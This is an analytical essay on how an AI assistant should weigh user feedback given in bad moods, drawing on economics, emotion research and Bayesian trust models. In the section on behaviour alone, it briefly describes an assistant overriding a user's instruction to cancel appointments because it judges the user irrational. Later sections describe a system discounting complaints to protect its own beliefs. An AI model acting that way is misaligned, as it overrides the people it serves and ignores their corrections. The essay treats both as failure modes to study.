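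Bernheim and Rangel deny that *meta-choices*, or choices about choices, can settle such conflicts, because a person also makes these at a particular time and in a particular state. The rested user made the Sunday rule, so it can't impartially decide between the user's rested and tired preferences. If the tired user says on Thursday, "Don't you dare ignore me", someone has to decide which statement counts. Asking the user to decide produces another meta-choice, which may also depend on mood, and there is no natural place to stop.

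The user's view can still be good evidence. Someone who has regretted most of the instructions they gave on evenings when they were tired knows something about those evenings that the assistant does not. But because of the empathy gap, a rested user may forget why a crowded plan seemed intolerable on Thursday. The rule would have more authority if the user had particular evenings in mind when making it and still accepted it when tired.

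If the user's view of the rule varies with mood, the assistant can start with whatever the user accepts in every mood. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's test for unambiguous choice to rules instead of plans. For example, the user may always agree that a dismissal should remove the plan for the night but not cancel the next day's appointments. Their views may conflict only on whether it should change what the assistant offers next week.

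To deal with the remaining conflict, the user could seek what Rawls calls *reflective equilibrium* by comparing general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revising either until they fit. The user might look back over the past month, find that the Sunday rule would have excluded a fair complaint about a 6 a.m. start, and narrow the rule to cover only insults and hasty cancellations. Rawls acknowledges that the judgments people begin with may affect the conclusions they reach. A review that included only what the user thought on good days would favour the calm view, so it also needs to include what the user said when tired or angry.

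If the user's views when tired and when rested still conflict, the assistant can consider which state the user will be in when the decision takes effect. For example, the tired user's objection should carry more weight in deciding whether to show plans on tired evenings, while the rested user's request should carry more weight when it protects a morning appointment from an impulse the night before.

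## Telling what mood a person was in, and what caused it

To treat reactions on hard evenings differently, the assistant has to identify those evenings. It can't observe the user's mood, so it has to estimate it from clues such as what the user says, how they type or how late it is. It also has to work out whether the plan itself caused the mood.

### Signals of mood and fatigue

The most direct way to learn a user's mood is to ask. A mood is largely how someone feels, and the user usually knows that better than an observer does. But an irritable user may resent the question and answer "fine" to avoid discussing it. People learn early to hide displeasure. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Pamela Cole in which preschool children unwrapped a disappointing gift, such as a broken pair of sunglasses, in front of an adult they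 didn't know. The children made themselves smile and said thank you.

Asking users about their mood can also change their reaction. If Schwarz and Clore were right that a mood stops affecting judgments once people notice its cause, a user who has just told the assistant about a dreadful meeting may judge the plan more fairly than one who hasn't. The assistant would then have good evidence that the user is in a bad mood, but less reason to discount the reaction.

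Other signals spare the user a question, but they measure something other than mood:

- **Wording** shows how someone chose to express themselves. Some people write curtly to everyone. But a message such as "6 a.m. again, really?" also shows what the annoyance is about, which the other signals rarely do.
- **Typing** speed and errors reflect movement and attention. A user with one hand on a bus rail makes as many mistakes as an angry one.
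- **Time of day** is, as noted earlier, only a rough guide to fatigue.
- **Voice** carries some information about whether a feeling is pleasant. Barrett and colleagues cite studies in which a caregiver's tone influenced what 14-month-olds would touch more than the caregiver's face or words did. But caregivers use their tone to communicate with a child, and a user muttering at a phone may not be trying to communicate anything.
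- **Physiology**, such as heart rate or sweating, reflects bodily arousal. According to Barrett and colleagues, such measures don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another. A racing heart fits anger, excitement or a flight of stairs. A wearable device's estimate of sleep is more useful, at least for fatigue.

*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers, mostly on systems that take users' feelings into account when recommending things such as music or films. The systems that use mood infer it from behaviour, circumstances and past use. Hasan and Bunescu warn that emotions and moods vary considerably between users and are hard to detect reliably in real time.

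Any accuracy figure for a mood detector also depends on what researchers treat as the person's true state. They usually rely on the person's own report, on observers' judgments, or on the assumption that a particular event made people feel a certain way. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers often call the result accuracy when it is agreement between judgments. If observers mistake concentration for anger, a detector that agrees with them 80% of the time will probably make the same mistake.

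### What faces show

To infer anger from a scowl, we need to know how often people scowl when they are angry and how often they scowl when they aren't. Barrett and colleagues call the first reliability and the second specificity. They found weak evidence of reliability and very little evidence about specificity.

An analysis of 47 studies covering 3,599 people found that the expected facial expression appeared in an average of 19% of emotional episodes. The average correlation between the intensity of an expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.32. Most of the studies did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion, so nobody could calculate what share of scowls, for example, came from people who weren't angry.

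Expressions may also depend on who is watching. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first and 25 of 119 in the second gave the kind of smile that supposedly shows genuine happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted that smile better than how happy the winners said they were. *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions* also found that an audience affects facial expressions, particularly in the lower face, so a user alone with a phone may show very little emotion.

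Later studies have not settled how closely faces match feelings. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that full expressions accompanied the predicted emotion about 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions were included. The intensity of the expression correlated with the intensity of the emotion at 0.30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.

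Both readings are reasonable, because a correlation of 0.30 is strong enough to interest psychologists but too weak to show what an individual is feeling. Suppose the intensity of expressions and the intensity of emotions both follow a bell curve, and a system flags the 15% of moments with the most intense expressions. Only about 28% of the flagged moments would also be among the 15% with the most intense emotion.

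*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* is more favourable. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, using 45,231 videos of people's reactions. Faces may therefore carry more information than the six standard expressions suggest. But finding a pattern across thousands of videos is easier than telling one user's mood from their face on a particular evening.

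People name the expressions in standard photographs with about 80% accuracy, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. But these photographs are a poor test of everyday mood reading because they show clear examples of each expression. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that actors given detailed scenarios used varied expressions for the same emotion, with moderate consistency only for fear, happiness and surprise. Observers also read the actors' faces differently when they knew the scenario. All of this research concerns emotions rather than moods, and a user can be gloomy all evening without ever looking sad.

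### Why most flagged reactions may be ordinary ones

Suppose a user gives 15% of their reactions in a bad mood, and a detector is right 80% of the time, whether or not the user is in a bad mood. Out of 1,000 reactions, the user gives 150 in a bad mood, and the detector flags 120 of them. It also wrongly flags 170 of the other 850. So only 120 of the 290 flagged reactions, or 41%, were given in a bad mood.

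The detector does badly because ordinary reactions are so much more common than bad moods that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a detector's usefulness, since one that never flagged anything would be right 85% of the time. To still catch 120 bad moods and have 80% of its flags be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 30 of the 850 ordinary reactions, so it would have to classify about 96.5% of them correctly.

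Combining two such detectors could help. If the assistant required both to flag a reaction, 74% of the flagged reactions would come from bad moods, but it would miss 54 of the 150 bad-mood reactions. This assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently. Detectors based on wording and typing may not, because a cheerful user who is late for dinner writes curtly and types carelessly, which could set off both.

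The assistant should also discount feedback less when it is unsure whether the user was in a bad mood. In the earlier example of a negative shift, a dismissal had a likelihood ratio of 4 on a rested evening and 1.9 on a bad one. If there is only a 41% chance that the user was in a bad mood, the ratio should be about 2.7. Starting from even odds, the assistant should then be 73% confident that the user dislikes the plans, compared with 66% if it were certain of the bad mood. This assumes that the user is equally likely to be in a bad mood whether or not they like the plans.

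### Consent and privacy

A record of someone's bad evenings could reveal grief, illness or trouble at home, and a user who shared a calendar to get plans has not agreed to that. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from *biometric data*, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. Since February 2025 it has banned such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes them as high-risk, a category whose obligations start later than the ban, and requires whoever uses them to inform the people exposed to them. Under the Act's preamble, emotions do not include physical states such as fatigue. The definition covers inferring mood from typing rhythm, according to guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, but not from text alone, because the wording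 of a message is not biometric data. An assistant could therefore avoid these rules by analysing only what the user writes, but data protection law would still apply, and users may find this just as intrusive. Asking permission and letting the user see and correct the record would address more of the problem than choosing a signal the Act doesn't cover.

### When the plan caused the mood

Even if the assistant knew the user's mood perfectly, it would also need to know what caused it. Suppose the assistant's plans irritate the user on 50% of evenings if the user dislikes them and on 10% if the user likes them. An irritated user dismisses the plan 95% of the time in either case, so if the assistant treats the irritation as unrelated to the plans, the dismissal is no evidence of whether the user likes them.

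But the irritation is five times as likely if the user dislikes the plans. An irritated dismissal should therefore raise the odds that the user dislikes them from even to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. A system that correctly recognised the irritation and discounted the dismissal because of it would discard evidence that the user dislikes the plans.

Timing can help identify the cause. If the user was already irritable before tonight's plan appeared, that plan did not start the mood. Earlier plans might have, and one theory of mood explains how.

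Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, propose that mood keeps a running total of how much better or worse things go than a person expects, with older outcomes gradually fading. In simplified form,

new mood = λ × old mood + a,

where a is positive if the latest outcome was better than expected and negative if it was worse, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the past fades. They argue that such a total would help people learn, because a run of similar outcomes could change their behaviour more than any one outcome would.

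Suppose λ is 0.9 and the plan is worse than expected by 1 on each of ten evenings. If nothing else affects the user's mood, it falls from 0 to about −6.5. On the eleventh evening the plan is exactly as good as expected, but the mood only recovers to −5.9, and the user dismisses the plan. An assistant that checked whether that evening's plan had caused the mood would find that it hadn't and might discount the dismissal, even though the mood fairly reflected the assistant's recent performance.

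Such a mood is still an imprecise record of the assistant's work, because it reflects everything in the user's life, and a few bad meetings could easily outweigh ten mediocre plans. It also depends on expectations. A user who has come to expect poor plans is no longer disappointed by them, so mood would reflect a recent decline in quality better than plans that had always been bad. Bennett, Davidson and Niv support their model mainly by showing that it can explain existing findings about mood. The model therefore gives the assistant a reason to consider its own past performance, but no way to calculate how much that performance contributed to the user's mood.

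### Why behaviour alone fits many explanations

The assistant might instead try to learn both what the user wants and how bad moods distort their choices from the user's behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. They also make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would add nothing.

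The simple first step of the argument is to pair any reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the behaviour the observer has seen. This pair fits the observed behaviour perfectly, so no behaviour can rule out any reward function. In the evening-plans example, each row of this table gives an explanation for why the user accepts plans on easy evenings and dismisses them on hard ones.

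| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| Plans every evening | Sensibly on easy evenings, but a hard day makes them refuse |
| Plans on easy evenings only | Always picks what they want |
| No plans at all | Accepts out of politeness, except after a hard day |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit that has nothing to do with their wants |
| Plans on hard evenings only | Always picks what they want least |

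The first row supports counting the feedback for less, the second supports showing plans only on easy evenings, and the third supports dropping the plans altogether. Observing the same behaviour on more evenings, however many, would not show which row is right.

Some of these explanations are absurd, and choosing the simplest one doesn't reliably rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come very close to that limit, because they add almost nothing to the behaviour. In the first, the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. In the second, they want exactly what they do at every moment. In the third, they want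 the opposite of what they do and always pick the worst option by their own standards.

A realistic explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates, such as how far a bad meeting lowers the chance that the user accepts a plan, and for how many hours. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so someone has to decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that realistic explanations are more complicated, and call this a conjecture. But they show that a realistic explanation is about as simple as its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite wants and the opposite biases. The assistant therefore can't use simplicity to work out whether the user likes or hates the plans.

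Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The argument assumes a reasonable language but doesn't define one precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann say that counting how long a program takes to run doesn't let simplicity identify the true explanation either.

A system that acts on its guess can do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some possible reward function. They also note that a system serving someone it considers irrational may have reason to take control away from that person. An assistant that settled on the first row of the table might keep the user's appointments on hard evenings even when told to cancel them.

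### What breaks the tie

People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what a person is likely to really want and what counts as reasonable behaviour.

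For example, the assistant might assume that the user chooses sensibly when rested. That would rule out the explanation that they accept plans only out of politeness. But it would also presuppose that the user is more trustworthy when rested than when tired, which is part of what is in dispute.

If a bad mood lowers the appeal of everything by about the same amount, the assistant could estimate that amount from the user's reactions to things it already knows they like, such as a favourite song. But if moods affect demanding tasks more than music, an estimate based on a song would be too low for those tasks.

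Independent measurements can also help identify the user's mood and its cause. The assistant could ask about the user's mood before showing the plan, show a short plan on some hard evenings and a long one on others, or ask again after a night's sleep. It could also check whether the user missed appointments on days without a plan. These measurements still rely on assumptions, such as that the user didn't want to miss the appointments, but many users would readily accept such assumptions.

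To learn how the user's choices go wrong, the assistant needs cases where it already knows what the user wants. For example, it could ask a tired user to find clashing appointments in a plan, then count how many the user misses, though this would measure only lapses of attention. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases and what they want in two separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

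The user's reasons can also help tell apart explanations that fit the same choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want money and think she has the better cards, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think he has the better cards. Someone who could follow her reasoning and knew what each step meant might be able to tell which it was. The assistant can't follow the user's reasoning that way, but a comment such as "too long" or "not tonight" shows more of it than the dismissal alone.

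### How wrong a model of behaviour can be

A system has to make assumptions about how people choose, so it matters how wrong those assumptions can be before the system fails. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this mathematically for a system with unlimited data. They consider two standards of success, one requiring the system to rank all courses of action correctly and the other requiring it only to identify the best ones.

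The model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates no errors by either standard. If the system only needs to find the best course of action, the logistic model works as long as the person takes every available action some of the time and takes the best ones most often in each situation. If the system needs the full ranking, the logistic model tolerates only one mistake, the wrong value of β discussed earlier.

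In these results, noise and a negative shift have sharply different effects. An assistant that ignored noise could still work out whether to show plans on hard evenings, as long as it treated hard and easy evenings as separate situations. It might misjudge how much the user cares, because it would assume one β when there were two. The guarantee fails once a negative shift is strong enough to make the user dismiss most of the plans they like, and the shift in the earlier example is exactly at that boundary.

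The standard models also lose their guarantee if the system is wrong about what follows from each action. Skalse and Abate's result requires the system to get the answer exactly right, and they expect small errors about consequences to do less damage if an approximate answer is good enough. Such errors could easily affect the evening plans. A user might dismiss the plan because they expect to see it again at breakfast. If the assistant assumes that a dismissal means they want no plan at all, it will infer the wrong preference however well it reads their mood.

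A system can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic. Suppose the plan covers the screen and the user has to dismiss it to read a message from their partner. On hard evenings there may be more messages to read. The user would then dismiss the plan more often on those evenings, and a mood detector might flag every dismissal, even though the user was only trying to reach the message.

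## How discounting can protect what the system already believes

An assistant can rarely tell what mood a user was in, so it may instead judge a reaction by how well it fits what the assistant has already learned. If the user has accepted forty plans and then calls the next one useless, the complaint looks out of character and is easy to blame on a bad evening. But this test makes the assistant doubt the user whenever they contradict what it has learned, even when the assistant is wrong.

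### Two ways to judge a source

Researchers can work out how far to trust a pregnancy test by comparing its results with who turned out to be pregnant. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this strategy *outcome-based*. In a *belief-based* strategy, people judge a source by how well its reports fit what they already believe. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you may find the idea very slightly more believable, but mostly you will trust the stranger less.

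A system that infers preferences can seldom use the outcome-based strategy, because no outcome as clear as a birth shows whether the user wanted the plan. The assistant can compare tonight's complaint with last week's acceptances, but those came from the same user and are also uncertain. A few outcomes come close to showing this, such as whether the user missed appointments on days without a plan, and they matter for the remedies discussed later.

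The two strategies are not completely separate. Von Sydow and colleagues note that nobody directly observes a pregnancy, only a growing belly and later a baby, so even outcomes rest on some trust. Outcomes can also be used indirectly. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) give the example of a court assessing a witness it has never heard by looking for speech patterns that past cases have linked to lying. An assistant could similarly rely on research about how tired people judge things, though this would support only a small discount.

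### Three complaints

The philosopher Erik Olsson built an influential model of belief-based updating. Let H be the hypothesis that the user likes the plans and P(H) the system's confidence in it. The user's reliability, x, is the probability that a report from the user is right, whether or not H is true. The system doesn't know x, so it keeps a distribution τ(x) over the possible values. The mean of that distribution, M, is its *trust* in the user. When the user praises a plan, the system makes two updates:

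new P(H) = M·P(H) / [M·P(H) + (1 − M)·(1 − P(H))]

new τ(x) = τ(x) · [x·P(H) + (1 − x)·(1 − P(H))] / [M·P(H) + (1 − M)·(1 − P(H))]

The first equation is Bayes' theorem, with the system's current trust as the reliability of the report. The second gives more weight to each possible reliability the better it predicted the report, given what the system believed beforehand. For a complaint, M swaps with 1 − M, and x with 1 − x. If the system already thought the user liked the plans, praise therefore raises its trust and a complaint lowers it.

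Suppose the system is 80% sure that the user likes the plans. Its distribution for the user's reliability is Beta(2,1), which rises in a straight line from 0 at a reliability of 0 and has a mean of 0.67. The user then complains several times in a row. The table compares Olsson's method with a system that keeps its trust at 0.67 and with an exact calculation that evaluates all the reports together, assuming they share one unknown reliability.

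| Complaints so far | Belief with fixed trust | Belief with Olsson's updates | Belief with the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

After three complaints, the exact calculation leaves the belief well above the fixed-trust result, so some resistance to the complaints is legitimate. Three complaints from one user are weaker evidence than complaints from three users whose reliability is independent, because a single fault, such as a habit of tapping "dismiss" to close the window, could explain all of them. In the exact calculation, n complaints in a row have a combined likelihood ratio of n + 1 in favour of disliking the plans, compared with 2 to the power n when trust is fixed, so the user has to complain seven times to move the system as far as three complaints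 would with fixed trust.

The rest of the resistance is a mistake. After three complaints, the exact calculation leaves two equally probable possibilities. Either the user dislikes the plans and reports well, with an average reliability of 0.83, or the user likes them and reports badly, with an average of 0.33. Belief and trust are linked because evidence that the user reports well would also be evidence that they dislike the plans. Olsson's method keeps the belief and the distribution for trust but treats them as independent again before each new report. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, trace the method's misweighting of evidence to this step.

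The mistake grows as complaints accumulate. By the sixth complaint, trust has fallen just below one half, so the system treats the user's reports as wrong more often than right. Every complaint after that raises its confidence that the user likes the plans, whereas in the exact calculation further complaints always lower it.

With Olsson's method, the result also depends on the order of the reports. If the user praises three plans and then complains about three, the belief ends at 0.82. If the complaints come first, it ends at 0.64. The exact calculation gives 0.80 both times, because equal numbers of praise and complaints cancel out. An assistant using Olsson's method would therefore rate its plans higher if the user was polite in the first week and candid in the second than if the order were reversed.

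Merdes and colleagues think the exact method is unrealistic for people, who would have to remember every report and redo the calculation each time. Software that logs a few hundred reactions could do this easily. Merdes and colleagues' deeper objection is that the starting assumptions about reliability affect the result no matter how many reports come in. Suppose that over 1,000 evenings the user complains 800 times and gives praise 200 times. The exact likelihood ratio is the number of complaints plus one, divided by the number of approvals plus one, or about 4. The system's belief falls from 80% to 50% and stays there as long as the user keeps complaining four times out of five. Either a user who dislikes the plans and reports correctly 80% of the time or one who likes them and reports correctly 20% of the time would produce this record. More of the same data can't distinguish the two,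 as with the explanations of behaviour in the previous section.

One response is to assume that no user is wrong more often than right. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann do this in a rival model, where a source either always tells the truth or answers at random. If the system starts with a one-third chance that the user is truthful, one complaint counts as much as in Olsson's model, but three lower the belief to 0.44. A random source would rarely produce three complaints in a row, so their agreement makes it more likely that the user is truthful. However, a single approval among the complaints would prove that the user answers at random, and the belief would return to 0.80. The model also cannot represent the negative shift described earlier.

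### What the simulations found

In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to compare ways of estimating the quality of evidence. Merdes and colleagues later extended this work. In each run, a simulated agent received ten reports about one claim from one source. The simulations varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 and how often claims of that kind were true, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Some agents updated their trust with Olsson's method, starting from Beta(2,1), while others kept it at 0.66.

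When the agents began with no opinion about the claim, updating their trust in the source made almost no difference to the accuracy of their beliefs. Von Sydow and colleagues add that agents that updated their trust did slightly worse on average when the source was right more often than wrong. These agents also couldn't detect a source that was usually wrong, although Olsson's model allows for such sources. An agent that begins with mild trust and repeatedly hears the same false claim comes to believe it, and then judges the source to be highly reliable.

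Updating helped more when the agents knew how often claims of that kind were true and used this as their starting belief. These agents estimated the source's reliability much better, at least when such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, and made noticeably smaller errors about misleading sources. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, likewise concludes that, with a single source, updating fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough.

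Accurate background knowledge also hurt the updaters in some cases. When the source was highly reliable and the starting belief was extreme, they did worse than the agents with fixed trust because they practically ignored the source. Suppose the makers of the assistant know that 95% of users like evening plans, so the assistant starts with a belief of 0.95 that any given user does. A user who dislikes them complains three times. With Olsson's updates, the belief falls to 0.90 after the first complaint, hardly moves after the second, and rises to 0.92 after the third. The assistant is right about most users, but it discounts complaints from the few who are different.

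In their 2024 simulations, Hahn and colleagues put the agents in networks of 30 to 90, where they received evidence from the world and could pass on their opinions. Each agent had a double that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated. Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure that it was false.

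Again, updating trust barely affected accuracy, but it did affect polarisation. Isolated agents sometimes became polarised if they updated their trust, but never if their trust was fixed. Communication polarised both kinds of agent and had a much larger effect than updating. Communication and updating could also reinforce each other, more so in larger networks.

An assistant that learns from one user is more like the isolated agents than the networked ones, so the stronger effect of communication may not apply to it. But the isolated agents all started with the same belief and drew on equally reliable evidence, and some still became almost certain of opposite conclusions. Two assistants might likewise reach opposite conclusions about two similar users because one user happened to complain early.

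Von Sydow and colleagues studied how beliefs developed in networks of 50 agents. Agents that communicated and updated their trust moved towards the truth faster at first. When the evidence was only moderately reliable, agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some groups of updaters had settled into opposing camps, each treating the other's reports as evidence for its own view. The early lead helps a system that has to decide after a handful of reactions, but it matters less for an assistant that will work with the same person for years.

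### How people treat sources who disagree with them

People also downgrade sources who tell them something unexpected. For *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues asked 131 people to rate the reliability of fictional sources from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim from each. In one case, a nurse recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.5 points and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1. In a repeat of the experiment with 79 online workers, expected claims raised the ratings again, but unexpected ones lowered them by only 0.2 points, which could have been due to chance.

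A third experiment, with 416 people, left out any mention of reliability. Participants read that a source had made an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated how convincing they found a second claim from the same source on a different subject. They rated the second claim 0.64 points more convincing if the first had been expected. Similarly, if a user's complaint about a plan surprises the assistant, the assistant could find what the user later says about music less convincing.

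None of this is obviously irrational, because a nurse who recommends valium for a cough probably is a worse guide to medicine, and the participants knew nothing else about the sources. To find out when the habit misleads people, researchers need to vary how often a source agrees with someone independently of how often it is right.

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) did this with a simple visual task. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, heard the opinion of one of several simulated advisers, and could then change their answer. About half the participants found out after each trial whether they had been right. In the first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own. Overall, participants rated advisers who were right 80% of the time higher than those right 60% of the time, and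 the lack of feedback made no clear difference.

Judging advisers by agreement can work in these conditions because two people who are usually right will usually agree, but agreement is a weak guide to accuracy. If a participant is right 70% of the time and an adviser 80%, they agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of trials. With an adviser who is right 60% of the time, the participant agrees on 54%. The advisers differ by 20 points in accuracy but only 8 points in agreement, and the gap in agreement would vanish if the participant were guessing.

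In the second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied agreement and accuracy separately, so that some advisers shared the participant's mistakes. Participants without feedback now rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent, and did not detectably distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Accurate advisers still influenced their answers slightly more. Participants with feedback relied mainly on accuracy but also gave some credit for agreement. In the third experiment, all advisers were equally accurate and agreed equally often overall. Participants without feedback gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they were already confident. Those with feedback rated that adviser lowest, since such advice adds little to what a person already knows.

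An assistant's situation is closer to the second experiment than to the first. Its estimate of the plans comes from the user's earlier reactions, so a new reaction that matches that estimate may repeat an old error. If the user accepted the first twenty plans out of politeness, another polite acceptance will look reliable and an honest complaint will look like a lapse.

### Four ways a discount can become self-protecting

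An ordinary rule about moods can produce this bias in at least four ways, even in a system that doesn't use Olsson's equations. None of the simulations or experiments above tested these in a working assistant, so we don't know how common they are.

An assistant can infer a bad mood from a complaint and then discount the complaint because of that mood. Suppose the earlier figures for a negative shift apply, with a bad mood on 15% of evenings. If the assistant sees only a rejection, the correct likelihood ratio is about 3.4, which already allows for the chance of a bad mood and lowers an 80% belief that the user likes the plans to 54%. If the assistant instead takes the rejection as proof of a bad mood and applies the bad-mood ratio of 1.9, the belief falls only to 68%. If it also ignores everything said in a bad mood, the belief stays at 80% however often the user complains.

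The inference about mood also depends on the belief it protects. After a rejection, an assistant that was certain the user liked the plans would put the chance of a bad mood at 31%, while one that was certain the user disliked them would put it at 17%, because it would have expected a rejection whatever the user's mood.

The assistant also introduces a bias if it checks for a bad mood only when a reaction is unwelcome. Suppose the user gave 50 positive and 50 negative reactions, and was in a bad mood for 30% of the negative ones. If the assistant halves the weight of those 15 and leaves the positive reactions alone, the negative reactions count for 42.5 and the positive share rises from 50% to 54%. With 48 positive and 52 negative reactions, the same rule would turn a majority against the plans into a 52% majority in favour.

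Checking both sides would not necessarily bring the figure back to 50%. If the user gave 10% of the positive reactions in a bad mood, halving their weight too would give a positive share of 53%. The share would still be above 50% because bad moods were more common among complaints, and whether that shift is justified depends on whether the moods caused the complaints. The extra percentage point in the earlier figure comes from checking only the complaints.

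The people who build the assistant can introduce the bias if they choose the discount rule after seeing its results. They might try discounting reactions after nine o'clock, after long meetings, after short nights or in messages without punctuation, and keep the rule whose results look most sensible. If they already think users like the plans, a rule that raises approval will tend to look sensible, and they could defend it sincerely because each of these signs is plausibly connected with fatigue. Suppose they have 100 reactions, half of them positive, and try ten useless rules that each drop 20 reactions at random. The rule most favourable to the plans will on average leave a positive share of about 54%. The problem shrinks with more data: with 1,000 reactions and rules that each drop 200, the most favourable rule would leave about 51%.

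Finally, discounting can keep a disliked practice going, which then produces more of the reactions the system discounts. Suppose the user complains about crowded plans five times a week, and the assistant ignores any complaint it attributes to a bad mood. In the first week it ignores one complaint and counts four. It keeps sending crowded plans, and by the fourth week the user is irritable on most evenings. The assistant now ignores three complaints and counts two, so its record shows complaints falling by half even though the user complains as often as before. Eventually the user may stop complaining, and the assistant may treat the silence as acceptance. It also never tries shorter plans, so it gets no reactions to them that could show it was wrong.

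This last problem can arise even when the discount was right at the start. The irritation may come from a hard month at work in the first week but from the plans by the fourth, and the discount is then wrong.

### When closer scrutiny is reasonable

Looking harder at surprising evidence is often sensible, though. *Knowledge through social networks*, by Hahn and colleagues, describes a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord and others gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two reports, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Participants found more flaws in the report they disagreed with, and both sides became more convinced of their original view. Psychologists have usually treated this as a clear case of bias, but Hahn and colleagues reply that rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they differ in their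 background knowledge or their view of the source.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly offered another defence in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People have limited time, and it makes sense to spend it examining evidence that conflicts with what they have good reason to believe. A chemist checks the instrument after an impossible reading, but rarely after an expected one. If people who look harder find a real flaw, or another good explanation of the evidence, that discovery is part of their evidence too, and they would be unreasonable to ignore it.

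The argument supports some discounts. If the user has happily accepted plans for a year and then angrily rejects one, the assistant may reasonably check the calendar. If it finds that an airline cancelled the user's flight ten minutes earlier, it has a reason to think the anger had another source, and that reason doesn't depend on what the assistant hoped to find.

But Kelly's defence covers what the scrutiny finds, and an assistant that examines only complaints also knows that some of the acceptances it didn't examine probably came from users who were distracted, cheerful for other reasons or too tired to read. If it finds flaws in 30% of complaints, it should not assume that none of the acceptances are flawed. It can investigate complaints first to save effort, but it then has to estimate how often the same search would have found flaws in acceptances.

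Scrutiny also differs from dismissal, but one can easily slide into the other, as shown by a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke that Gilbert Harman published in 1973. Suppose I know that something is true. Then any evidence against it must be misleading, since it points towards something false. I don't want to be misled, so it seems I should resolve now to ignore all such evidence in future. The conclusion is absurd, because it would allow anyone who knows something to ignore all future evidence against it. Harman's answer is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If I no longer know the thing after hearing the evidence, I can no longer use that knowledge to dismiss the evidence.

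The assistant can fall into a version of this trap without being certain of anything. If it starts out 80% confident that the user likes the plans and gives complaints a trust of 0.67, one complaint should lower its confidence to 67%, which is also the probability that the complaint is misleading. If it instead ignores the complaint as probably misleading, its confidence stays at 80%, and it will ignore the second complaint for the same reason. Because it never adds the complaints up, it doesn't reach the conclusion that three of them should support at fixed trust, which is that the user probably dislikes the plans.

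The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled the long-run harm from such habits in *First Impressions Matter* (1999). In their model, a person receives a series of signals about which of two hypotheses is true. Whenever the person leans towards one, there is a fixed chance that they misread a contrary signal as supporting it. They don't know that they do this, and otherwise update by Bayes' theorem. Rabin and Schrag show that such a person becomes overconfident and, if the bias is strong enough, may end up almost certain of a falsehood even after an unlimited number of signals.

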